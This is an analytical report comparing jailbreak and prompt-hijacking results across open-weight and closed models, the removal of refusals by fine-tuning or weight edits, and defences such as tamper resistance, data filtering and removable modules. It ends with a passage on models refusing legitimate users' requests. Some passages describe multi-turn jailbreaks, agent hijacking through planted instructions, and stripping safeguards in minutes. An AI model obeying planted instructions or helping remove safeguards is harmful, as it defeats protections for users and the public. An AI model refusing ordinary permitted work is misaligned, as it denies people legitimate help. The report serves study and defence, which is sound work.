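So hostile prompts can get past the safeguards of closed models about as easily as those of the weakest open-weight ones. But multi-turn attacks are not always more dangerous than single messages. All three of Amazon's Nova models resisted multi-turn attacks much better, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that safeguards generally weaken over a conversation.

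The new results also count against the idea that developers' priorities explain the differences, because much of the variation is between models from the same company. Google, whose attention to safety was supposed to explain Gemma's low rate, has the second-highest multi-turn rate among the closed models. Grok's rate halved when the testers switched on reasoning, which lets the model work through a problem before answering, and xAI's priorities can't have changed between the two runs. OpenAI's smaller models, GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, had rates of about 12%, half that of the full-size GPT-5.4.

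In a post about the two studies, Cisco calls multi-turn vulnerability "a structural property of the current frontier" and denies that it results from open-weight alignment choices or a capability-first approach. But it also says the gap between single-turn and multi-turn rates tends to be larger for labs that publicly emphasise capability. Both claims could be true if all models share the weakness and labs' priorities affect its size. The table above offers little support for the second claim, and the post doesn't show how Cisco scored each company's public emphasis.

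The average multi-turn attack success rate was 27.5% for the 15 closed models and 64.2% for the eight open-weight ones. The studies differ too much for this gap to show how much publishing weights reduces safety. The closed-model study used a larger set of prompts, which Cisco had curated partly for their high success rates. It counted attacks, averaging nearly five per conversation, while the earlier study described its unit as the conversation. It relied on verdicts already recorded in Cisco's data and does not specify the mix of human and automated review behind them. Its models were also newer. Cisco did not retest any of the eight open-weight models alongside the closed ones, which would have given the two studies a common reference point.

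It is also uncertain whether either study isolated built-in safeguards. Conley and Chang say they tested "base-model behavior", without the content filters of a finished product. But they reached the models through the providers' interfaces, where a provider may run filters that customers can't see, and they don't establish that any such filters were off. If any were on, the rates for those models reflect system-level safeguards as well as built-in ones. The open-weight study has the same problem to a lesser degree, because Chang and colleagues ran some models on their own equipment and reached others through an interface, and they don't identify which.

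Cisco again has a commercial interest in the finding, because weakness in every model gives it more potential customers for protection than weakness in open-weight models alone would. The post goes on to argue that the "security perimeter" has to move outside the model, and names the Cisco product that would help.

### Government evaluations

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has no product to sell but has a stake in how US and Chinese models compare. It evaluated three DeepSeek models in September 2025, after the Trump administration instructed it to assess Chinese AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the most secure of the three, R1-0528, answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a technique for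 getting past refusals), compared with 8% for the US models. In the same announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

The politics don't account for a difference of that size. CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights itself, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes, so DeepSeek's own service could not have affected the result. One of the four US models, gpt-oss, is also open-weight, so the evaluation doesn't simply compare open models with closed ones. However, NIST's summary gives one figure for the US group and doesn't show how gpt-oss did alone.

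The evaluation also covered agent hijacking, in which hostile instructions reach a model through the material it is working on rather than from its user. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on the US frontier models. For a company whose agent reads incoming email, hijacking may matter more than jailbreaks, because it can happen even when the company and its users are honest.

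DeepSeek's newer model seems to have the same weakness under attack. In *Security Stress Test*, the research organisation FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on requests involving weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model blocked every direct request, but low-skill attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. One publicly available jailbreak, written for the model's predecessor, worked without any changes.

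CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports more mixed results for another Chinese developer. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. It refused most of 30 malicious requests about cyberattacks, both with and without the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it. It resisted attacks tailored to each model for longer than the other open-weight models in the test, but not for as long as the closed US models. CAISI, whose comparisons included DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, judged GLM-5.2 potentially more robust than the other Chinese models it had evaluated.

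GLM-5.2 did worse elsewhere. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the US ones. It never refused any of ten tasks that involved developing a working software exploit, with no openly malicious framing. A model that refuses requests that sound malicious may still do the same work when the request sounds routine.

CAISI tested the closed US models as they are available to the public, with system-level safeguards switched on, including any specialised filters the developer had set up. It ran these open-weight models with no added safeguards, as a self-hosting deployer might. The comparison is sensible for an organisation choosing between a closed service and hosting its own model without safeguards. It doesn't show that Anthropic or OpenAI train better refusals than Z.AI, because a filter may have stopped some of the requests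 that the closed models appear to have refused.

### Academic comparisons under stronger attacks

Young's study tested ten large models, including two that Cisco had also tested (DeepSeek V3.1 and gpt-oss-20b), and gave the attacker more chances to succeed than Cisco had. For each of 100 harmful goals, the attacker could try up to six lines of conversation, each up to five turns long. DeepSeek V3.1 also generated the attacker's prompts. Across the ten models, 839 of the 1,000 attempts succeeded.

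The table shows his results alongside Cisco's multi-turn rates and those from *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026). *ContextualJailbreak*, from the University of Murcia and IBM Research, presents an automated search for effective attacks and applies it to 50 harmful goals. Where the studies tested different versions, the table gives the version.

| Model family | Cisco, multi-turn | Young | Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues |
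|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 93% (Large 2) | 100% (Large 3) | |
| Llama | 87% (3.3 70B) | | 100% (3.1 70B) |
| Qwen3 | 86% (32B) | | 100% (8B) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 80% | 99% | |
| GLM | 48% (4.5-Air) | 99% (4.6) | |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40% | 78% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b | | 73% | 90% |
| Gemma 3 | 26% (1B) | 100% (12B) | |
| Kimi K2 | | 97% | |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | | 42% | |

Among the models that appear more than once, OpenAI's resisted hostile prompts best. They did better than DeepSeek and Mistral in both Cisco's test and Young's, and the larger one was the only model that Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues failed to defeat on every goal. Gemma and GLM scored well in Cisco's test, but those scores don't carry over to larger or newer models in the same families. Young found no significant relationship between a model's number of parameters and its success rate, but his smallest model had 12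 billion parameters, so his data don't cover models with one billion.

Kimi K2 Thinking, a version of Moonshot's model that reasons at length before it answers, had the lowest rate in Young's study, 55 points below ordinary Kimi K2. Young attributes the difference to the reasoning, but Kimi K2 Thinking is a separate release, and its training may have differed in other ways. Cisco's result for Grok is a cleaner comparison because the testers changed only one setting, and it also suggests that reasoning helps. However, Young cites work in which attacks aimed at the reasoning itself made reasoning models less safe, so a deployer can't count on reasoning to help against every attacker.

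Young's judging method has a weakness common in this kind of research. DeepSeek V3.1 was the attacker, the main judge and one of the ten targets. Young had Llama Guard 3, a guardrail model from Meta, judge a sample of 500 conversations, and it agreed with DeepSeek on 78.8% of them. In 74 of the disagreements only DeepSeek counted a success, and in 32 only Llama Guard did. Young argues that this tendency to overcount strengthens his findings, but overcounted successes make models look weaker than they are. If Llama Guard was right throughout, DeepSeek's success rate for the sample was about eight percentage points too high. A model with a 99% attack success rate would still be highly vulnerable after a correction of that size, but the correction could affect comparisons among the more resistant models.

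Young also counted the queries each attack took, which is a better measure of the value of refusals than the success rates. The attack on Mistral Large 3 took 893 queries for all 100 goals, including queries to the attacking and judging models. The attack on gpt-oss-20b took 24,456, or 27 times as many. The whole experiment cost about $2,400, so if every query cost the same, the attacks cost roughly 22 cents per goal against Mistral and $6 against gpt-oss, and neither amount would stop a determined person.

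The number of requests to the target itself may matter more, at about 80 per goal for gpt-oss-20b and about one for Mistral. A deployer running a service has a reasonable chance of noticing 80 suspicious requests and closing the account, but there is no deployer to notice them when someone runs the model on a private computer.

### Why the rates differ so much

The published version of gpt-oss-20b has appeared in enough tests to show how far a success rate depends on the tester:

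| Test of gpt-oss-20b | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, as Chang and colleagues cite them | 2–4% |
| Cisco, single-turn | 6% |
| Cisco, multi-turn | 40% |
| Young | 78% |
| Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues | 100% |

These tests used different requests and judges, so the differences between rows don't reflect the attack alone. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues came closer to isolating the attack's effect by running several attacks on gpt-oss-120b with the same 50 goals and the same judge. A method that disguises the text of a request succeeded less than 2.5% of the time, jailbreaks written by people 8%, an older multi-turn method 56% and their own search 90%. A developer who ran only the first two could have accurately reported low success rates and missed the model's weakness to the others.

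The choice of prompts can have just as large an effect. Cisco's single-turn rate for DeepSeek V3.1 was 18%. CAISI tested the same model at about the same time and ranked R1-0528, with a rate of 94%, as the most secure of the DeepSeek models, which implies that V3.1's rate was at least as high. Cisco had sampled from many techniques, including some that presumably work badly, while CAISI used one that works well. In early 2025, Cisco had tested the original DeepSeek R1 with the University of Pennsylvania, using 50 common jailbreak prompts, and reported a rate of 100%, according to Fortune (2025).

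Testers have even more to decide with multi-turn attacks. *MT-JailBench* (2026) lists the number of turns, the number of strategies tried and the choice of judge among the factors that affect the result, along with the quality of the attack. One method may therefore beat another only because it had a larger search budget. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated 160 plain requests 50 times each on an older model, Llama 2 7B, without any jailbreak, and got at least one answer that counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on the same model. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the judges differed, but much of the jailbreak methods' apparent success may have come from repeated attempts.

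Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate the same thing, with the same kind of attacker, the same resources and the same definition of success, and each estimate must be accurate. Cisco's comparison of open-weight models with each other roughly meets the first condition, but a comparison between its two studies does not. The second condition is harder to check because judges can make more mistakes with some models than with others. One earlier team found that its judges often misclassified a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made this mistake with other models. Studies can address this problem by reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model. Cisco reports no accuracy for its judge, and Young reports a single level of agreement across all ten models.

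Comparisons between open and closed models are especially likely to fail the first condition. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues took 40 of their most harmful successful attacks on gpt-oss-120b and tried them unchanged on closed models. The attacks worked 70% of the time on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but only 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 15% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The lower rates for Claude agree with Cisco's results. But the attacks came from a search that targeted open-weight models, and the closed models were not searched in the same way. A search aimed at Claude would probably have done better than 17.5%, though the study doesn't show how much better.

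The same experiment shows that attackers can use an open-weight model to prepare attacks on closed ones. They can practise on it privately and without limit, then send only the successful attempts to a monitored service. Strong refusals in the open-weight model don't prevent this, and they might even help the attacker if overcoming them requires finding better attacks.

### Success rates and real harm

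Conley and Chang warn that their success rates reflect deliberately difficult prompts and are not estimates of how often such incidents happen in the world. A 90% success rate doesn't mean that 90% of would-be criminals get what they want from a model. Estimating the real-world frequency would also require data on how many people try and what they do after a refusal.

The rates also count very different kinds of failure equally, so a swear word adds as much to the total as usable help with a killing. In Cisco's closed-model study, multi-turn attacks succeeded in 61% of cases about murder and 41% of attempts to extract a system prompt. In single-turn attacks, profanity was among the types of content that models let through most often. A company may have good reasons to prevent all of these.

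An answer can count as a success even if it is of little use. CAISI's biology test measures whether a model complies and how much detail it gives, but not whether the detail is correct. CAISI also found that jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so an attacker may get past a refusal but receive a worse answer. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues use a stricter scale than most, on which a success is a nearly complete answer that a competent person could carry out with modest further work. Even on that scale, the score is a model's assessment of the text. Measuring harm would require comparing what people accomplish with and without the model, and none of these studies includes that comparison.

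A buyer can't judge a model's risk from jailbreak results alone, because risk also depends on capability. A one-billion-parameter model that fails against a quarter of jailbreak attempts may be less dangerous than a leading model that fails against a twentieth, because the small model knows less and makes more mistakes. GLM-5.2 is safer than its Chinese rivals by several of CAISI's measures, but it is also better at cyberattacks than any earlier open-weight model CAISI had tested, and it helped with exploits whenever the testers asked.

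All these figures understate the danger from people who remove the refusals, which is why CAISI calls its own results a lower bound.

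## What happens to safeguards when the weights are modified

Unlike a jailbreak, which has to work each time someone uses it, a change to the weights has to work only once, because the altered model and every copy of it will keep complying with requests the original would have refused. Some people remove the refusals on purpose. Others weaken them by accident while adapting a model for an ordinary job, such as solving maths problems. A company that damages a safeguard by accident can switch to a gentler method and test the result. Someone who wants the refusals gone will do neither, so the safeguard itself has to withstand the attempt.

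### Deliberate removal

In May 2026 the Financial Times removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* reprints the FT's account. The altered model answered questions about a poison that the original had refused to discuss. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 also complied with requests about chemical weapons and credit card theft, in tests that involved the security company Alice.

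The account shows how little skill it now takes to remove safeguards, though it doesn't establish that the answers were correct or went beyond what a search engine would have found. Alice's chief executive told WXXI News that removal used to need a senior employee at a leading AI lab, and that a laptop costing about $400 is now enough. Alice sells safety testing to AI developers and gains from alarm about this, but the newspaper's own result also suggests that removal takes little skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, but lack of skill is becoming less of an obstacle.

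Google called the removal of safeguards "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said that it tests its models rigorously before launch. Meta declined to comment. The developer of one widely used removal program told the Financial Times that he had removed Gemma 4's safeguards within 90 minutes of its release.

### How common stripped models are

In 2024, Hugging Face listed about 600 models whose safeguards had been removed with one popular technique, and by May 2026 it listed over 6,000, according to WXXI News. By October, a search of the site for the technique's name returned more than 8,000 models, according to CBS News. The number of listings has grown quickly, but many are copies of one another.

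A fuller count, in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), links 12,360 models and datasets to the removal of safeguards: 3,471 original stripped models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 blends of several models and 178 malicious datasets. The compressed copies, about two-thirds of the total, add little variety but let a stripped model run on cheaper machines. The researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific producers had published. GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 candidates.

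*Learning From the Best* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had 2,669,509 public model repositories on 28 February 2026. Stripped models and their copies make up less than half of one percent of that total. Their share among language models must be higher, because the total also includes models for images, speech and other uses.

Counts of "uncensored" models also depend on how the term is defined. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) counts 11,598 among roughly 700,000 models, or about 1.7%, in data through March 2025. But its list includes GPT-J and GPT-Neo, early models that had no refusal training to remove.

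Estimates of downloads vary far more. Alice (2026) counted over 4,800 models whose safeguards had been removed with the popular technique, and 3.5 million downloads in April. A month later, the author of the removal program claimed that models made with his program alone had 13 million downloads. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* gives only the average number of downloads per model, which implies a total of about 179 million.

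| Source of the figure | Models | Downloads | Downloads per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | over 4,800 | over 3.5 million | about 730 |
| Author of the removal program | over 3,500 | 13 million | about 3,700 |
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | 11,598 | about 179 million | 15,461 |

The first two rows are hard to reconcile, since the second covers fewer models and dates from only a month later. The program's author also has a reason to prefer a large number.

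Even an accurate download total can overstate or understate the number of users. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of how people use open models, explains that automated systems and repeated requests inflate downloads, especially for small models. Downloads can also understate use, because an organisation may download a model once and then serve it to thousands of people. The report finds that downloads generally follow the same trends as other usage data, so growth in downloads of stripped models is decent evidence of growing interest in them.

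Downloads of models stripped of their safeguards are weak evidence of misuse. People download them to write pornography, to study cyberattacks or to avoid refusals, and nobody else can see what they ask once the model is on their own computer. WXXI News describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI, and a member of a cybercrime forum who recommended a program for removing safeguards to someone planning scam calls. These cases show that some people with bad intentions know about stripped models, but not how many succeed or whether the models gave them anything they didn't already have.

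Software built on models stripped of their refusals is a better sign that these models are spreading beyond enthusiasts. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* identifies 1,643 GitHub projects that integrate or recommend such a model, or use one by default. Someone who installs one of these programs may use such a model without having chosen it.

### Refusals lost by accident

Most people who modify a model aren't trying to remove its safeguards. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) traced how the models downloaded from Hugging Face derive from one another. Models adapted by supervised fine-tuning received 21% of downloads, models with further pretraining 16%, and quantized models 4%. (Quantization stores each weight less precisely so the model fits on a smaller machine.) Another 7% went to models that had been modified two or more times.

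Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning can undo safety training even when the new data are harmless. They tested Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) draws on this work to argue that restricting open-weight models does not fix the underlying weakness. The paper is right about the weakness, but a company that runs a fine-tuning service can inspect the training data and refuse to serve the fine-tuned model.

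A model can lose its safeguards quickly during fine-tuning. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers start with a model whose attack success rate on a standard set of harmful requests is close to 0%, fine-tune it on data with no harmful content and no examples of refusal, then send the same requests again. The rate typically rises sharply, and in some earlier experiments the full increase occurred within as few as 100 training examples.

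*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless school maths problems substantially weakened the safety of two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, though less than training on harmful data did. The researchers trained LoRA adapters, which leave the original weights unchanged, so keeping those weights intact doesn't protect a model's refusals. A new method that reduces how much training alters the internal features involved in refusing preserved much more of the models' safety and kept their maths scores competitive. The researchers were testing their own method, but the result suggests that people who modify a model can avoid some accidental loss of safety if they try.

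Casper and colleagues list other changes besides fine-tuning that can impair a model's safety, including quantization, merging (combining the weights of several models into one) and pruning (deleting weights or connections that seem to contribute little). People often make these changes to save memory or to combine two models' strengths. If a company downloads a model that has been fine-tuned, merged and compressed since the developer tested it, any of those steps may have weakened its safeguards.

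### Why trained refusal is shallow

Refusal training comes after pretraining, uses far less data and changes much less of the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier team's description of fine-tuning as usually adding a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain in place. A little more training on a related task is then enough to bring those abilities back.

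*When Safety Routing Breaks* gives a similar explanation, in which refusal depends on a kind of routing late in the model's processing that steers harmful requests towards a refusal and leaves other requests alone. On this account, ordinary fine-tuning disturbs the routing, probably because nothing in the new data rewards the model for keeping it. The model's knowledge of chemistry or computer code survives because it is stored elsewhere. The account also explains why someone who modifies a model and notices the damage can often repair it.

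Removing the refusals need not make the model less capable, because refusing involves so little of it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that when OpenAI trained a version of gpt-oss to stop refusing, its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its performance on tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

### Training a model to resist tampering

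One response is to make the refusals harder to train away. Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a well-known method for this in 2024. During training, the developer simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, checks whether the safeguard survives, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack achieves less. After many rounds, the model should resist attacks like the simulated ones.

Real attackers can use attacks unlike the simulated ones. Qi and colleagues re-examined such defences later in 2024 and found that they could fail after modest changes to the test conditions. Defences that did hold up tended to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency. O'Brien and colleagues left Tamirisa's method out of their comparison for these reasons, and because it was expensive and delicate to run.

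Casper and colleagues describe the same gap across the field. Developers of defences often report that a model withstands thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. When other teams attack those defences, the best last only several hundred training steps, each of which is one update to the weights.

Part of the explanation may be that researchers decide in advance how much training the attacker gets. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) let the attacker train for longer. They applied six defences to four open-weight models, continued the same harmful training for three full passes through the data, and measured harmfulness and general ability along the way. All 72 defended models ended more harmful than they had been at release. With the most aggressive training, the defended versions of Llama 3.1 ended almost as harmful as the undefended one.

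There were exceptions. One defence kept harmfulness low on one model, and some attacks succeeded only by damaging the model's general ability, which makes it less useful to someone who wants a capable assistant. But *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) shows that defences built against fine-tuning remain vulnerable to other ways of overcoming refusals, which need no fine-tuning and take fewer resources.

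People who remove a model's safeguards can share the modified version, so attackers don't each have to overcome the defence themselves. The defence therefore has to outlast the most capable person who is willing to publish such a version. For a popular model, increasing the time needed to remove the safeguards from ten minutes to a day is unlikely to achieve that.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

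Another kind of safeguard is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start, so that removing its refusals reveals nothing. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in 2025 by training several models from scratch, each with the same design and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on ordinary data and the others on data without material on dangerous biology.

The filter had two stages. A program first checked every document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen", and passed any document with at least two of them to a small language model trained to recognise dangerous biology. A stricter version skipped the second stage and discarded every document flagged in the first, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training set. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

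The researchers tested the models' biology knowledge with questions from WMDP, the multiple-choice test that Meta ran on Muse Glimmer. They found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing among four options would score 25%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868, and made a second version that never presented the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their general abilities showed no decline.

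The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the excluded subjects by training them on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. This took about 10,000 steps and 17 hours on two high-end chips. The models still showed substantial resistance to learning the material. The researchers estimate that filtering remained effective for more than ten times as long as the best safeguards added after pretraining.

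The protection from filtering also survived fine-tuning on harmless text. The team fine-tuned both filtered models and models protected by circuit breaking, a method applied later in training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, on Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, whereas the filtered models showed no increase in knowledge of dangerous biology. This gives filtering a considerable advantage over trained refusal for companies that want to adapt a model without weakening its safeguards.

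O'Brien and colleagues don't claim that 10,000 steps is a high barrier. Anyone equipped to run 100 steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost, and Casper and colleagues estimate that such an attack costs perhaps tens of dollars. Finding good training material may be harder. The WMDP materials cost more than $200,000 to produce, though they are a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous information. It is unknown how much a shortage of data would hold back a serious attacker.

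OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss, for which it roughly halved its use of several biology datasets. The company compared it with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. After OpenAI trained both models to stop refusing, they did about equally well on biology. Casper and colleagues conclude that the success of filtering may depend on the details. One possible reason for the difference is that a model can learn a great deal from half of a dataset, while O'Brien's team tried to remove every document on the subject, which also removed many harmless ones.

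Filtering training data seems to work for specialised facts but not for general tendencies. Two other teams removed toxic and other harmful text from their training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it, but doesn't need the details of a virus. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago raised a related objection, telling the Financial Times that a model trained without the dangerous material may be too "naive" to notice that someone is using it for harm.

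The team also added documents with false information about dangerous biology to the training data, hoping to make the true facts harder to learn later, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. Training on these documents often raised the models' test scores, perhaps because it made them more familiar with the subject.

All of these results come from one subject and from small models without chat training, tested on multiple-choice questions. The approach is harder to apply in cybersecurity, because defenders need much of the knowledge that attackers need.

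### When the knowledge comes from outside

A model trained on filtered data can still use the missing facts if they appear in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and asked each one twice, once alone and once with the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the summary. Much of the protection from filtering can therefore be lost if an attacker supplies the right documents or the model has a search tool.

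Circuit breaking made models worse at using dangerous material included in their prompts, and combining it with filtering gave the broadest protection. But every defence failed when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and included the material in its prompt.

How serious this is depends on what the model adds to the documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for the material could simply read it, so the model would offer little extra help. Casper and colleagues are less sure, because human experts are better than novices at finding answers in their own field, and a model that knows biology may likewise search and combine sources better than one that doesn't. They know of no test of this in large models. If so, filtering would still reduce the help an attacker receives, even when it doesn't block the answer to a single question.

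### Removable modules

Filtering is also a blunt instrument, according to Anthropic, because it yields one model with one set of abilities. A developer that wants a second version for, say, a vetted biosecurity laboratory has to train another model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between the firm AE Studio and Anthropic, describes an attempt to get several versions from one training run.

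Their model has a large core, which handles general knowledge, and a small module for each sensitive subject. In each layer, the output is the sum of the parts that are switched on:

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

h_in is the layer's input, E₁ is the core, E₂ to E_N are the modules, and each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. Every training document has a label. A general document updates the core, while a document about virology always updates the virology module but updates the core only part of the time (half, in the main experiment). Knowledge specific to virology therefore collects mostly in its module, and deleting the module removes most of it.

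The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and four modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Roland and colleagues measured how much knowledge of each subject remained with a "compute ratio". If the model predicts virology text only as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training, its ratio for virology is 0.6. The ratio never falls to zero, because general knowledge of English helps the model predict text on any subject.

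By this measure, deleting a module worked about as well as never training the model on the data. In a smaller trial with children's stories, one deleted topic scored 0.61, against 0.65 for a model that had never seen it, while the topics that were kept averaged 0.95. The modular model needed a fifth of the computing power of five separately filtered models. It also worked better with imperfect labels, which any developer using web-scale data will have. With half the labels missing, subjects averaged 0.60 after deletion and 0.85 in models trained on filtered data.

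Before publishing an open-weight model, the developer would have to delete the sensitive modules. Switching them off would not be enough, because anyone with the weights could switch them back on and restore the ability in full. With the modules deleted, the developer could release a public version without the sensitive subject and offer a complete version to organisations it has checked, as the malware analyst's case requires. The complete version would still have to stay on controlled servers or with recipients who can be trusted not to leak it.

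There is less evidence that deletion lasts than that filtering does. Roland and colleagues tried to restore deleted knowledge by training on about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 of what O'Brien's team used. They describe this as a limited adversary and expect more data to restore part of the ability, even in a filtered model. They tested models of up to 5 billion parameters, and the larger ones separated kept and deleted subjects better.

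The researchers measured how well the models predict text, not whether they can help with a dangerous task. They also don't know whether chat and refusal training would preserve the separation, and no method can neatly separate subjects that overlap heavily. In a post with the same title, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, they call the work preliminary and say that Anthropic has not applied it to its production models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, nevertheless cited it in a July 2026 post as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. He also wrote there that guardrails are very difficult to apply to open weights. Anthropic helped develop the method and sells closed models, so it has an interest in both the method's success and that view.

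### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer that can't prevent tampering can still test before release what tampering would produce, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss in 2025. The researchers assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train gpt-oss much further. They removed the model's refusals, then trained one version for biology, with specialist data and a web browser, and another for cybersecurity.

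The comparison models were o3, which ran without its refusals in the biology tests, and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, ran four more biology tests.

| Test | Result for the fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests, against o3 | One point better on one, worse on three |
| SecureBio's four tests, against o3 | About the same on average |
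| SecureBio's four tests, against DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing | About 3 to 5 points better |
| Written answers on biological threats, against the three open-weight models | No clear difference |
| Finding errors in laboratory work, against the three open-weight models | Clearly better |
| Cybersecurity, against o3 | Never better |

The published gpt-oss scored zero on the written test on biological threats because it declined to answer. After the fine-tuning, it scored above the researchers' estimate of about 20% for human experts, a capability that testing only the published model would have missed. On other tasks, such as debugging laboratory protocols, the fine-tuned model stayed below the experts.

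In cybersecurity, the extra training made almost no difference. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Its failures came mostly from poor time management and clumsy use of tools. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* reports that OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the company's "High" risk level in either field. SecureBio's part in the testing is valuable because OpenAI was judging its own product and wanted to release it. SecureBio's results were less reassuring than OpenAI's own, since gpt-oss performed as well as o3.

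The study is good evidence that gpt-oss posed little marginal risk in August 2025, since it added little to what people could already do with other open-weight models. OpenAI did not fine-tune the other models or give them the same tools, so it probably overestimated gpt-oss's lead over them. This makes its conclusion more credible, because correcting the error would make the lead smaller.

The tests probably understate absolute risk. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools simple, and that an attacker might gain more by putting back the documents that the filter had removed. A real attacker could also use techniques invented after the test, since the weights remain available. Most of the biology tests measure knowledge and problem-solving on paper, which are only part of what it takes to cause harm.

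The result also can't be carried over to later models. The researchers warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases. They also expect that if progress continues, even small open-weight models may reach the "High" level, and developers will then need new methods, such as ways to prevent hostile fine-tuning. The defences tested since their study don't yet meet that need.

### Tests of newer models

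As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, for which the developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Most technical reports for such models contained no tampering tests.

Some developers may run these tests without publishing the results. A person close to Meta told the Financial Times that the company assesses its open models' capabilities before release and withholds any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. This account doesn't make clear whether Meta tests a version with the refusals removed and extra training added, and outsiders have no results to check.

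The need has grown since 2025 because the open-weight models that OpenAI used for comparison now have more capable successors. One is Kimi K3, which its developer, Moonshot, says outperforms some leading closed models on certain tasks. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point proposes testing every model's resistance to safeguard removal before open release. Buyers could use the results to compare models, but present evidence suggests that most models would fail quickly. OpenAI measured the harm a model could do after its safeguards are removed, which is more relevant to deciding whether to publish the weights.

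## What refusals cost legitimate users

A determined attacker can remove the refusals from an open-weight model, but they still affect everyone who uses the model as published. Many of these users, including students, doctors and security staff, have good reasons to ask about malware, poisons or weapons, and over-refusal denies them help.

### Why a request doesn't reveal intent

The malware analyst's questions could equally come from an attacker, and the model sees only the text. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, argue that nobody can reliably deduce a user's intent from the request alone. The researchers, most of them at the AI security company Irregular, gave three leading models two requests for the same actions, which involved taking credentials from a company's cloud storage. All three refused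 the request with an openly malicious introduction and complied with the other, so an attacker who knows this can leave the introduction out.

A claim of good intent is no more reliable, since attackers can make one too. A job and permission from the systems' owner distinguish the analyst from an attacker, but the model can't check either.

Linder and colleagues therefore propose judging a request by its technical content. A developer would consider how much of an attack the answer would complete, how harmful that attack would be and how much expertise the answer supplies. The developer would then weigh these factors against the benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users ask for such help. This gives the developer grounds to allow common defensive requests and refuse rare, dangerous ones, though it still doesn't identify the person asking. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker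 can split an attack into small requests that each look harmless.

### What a stricter threshold does

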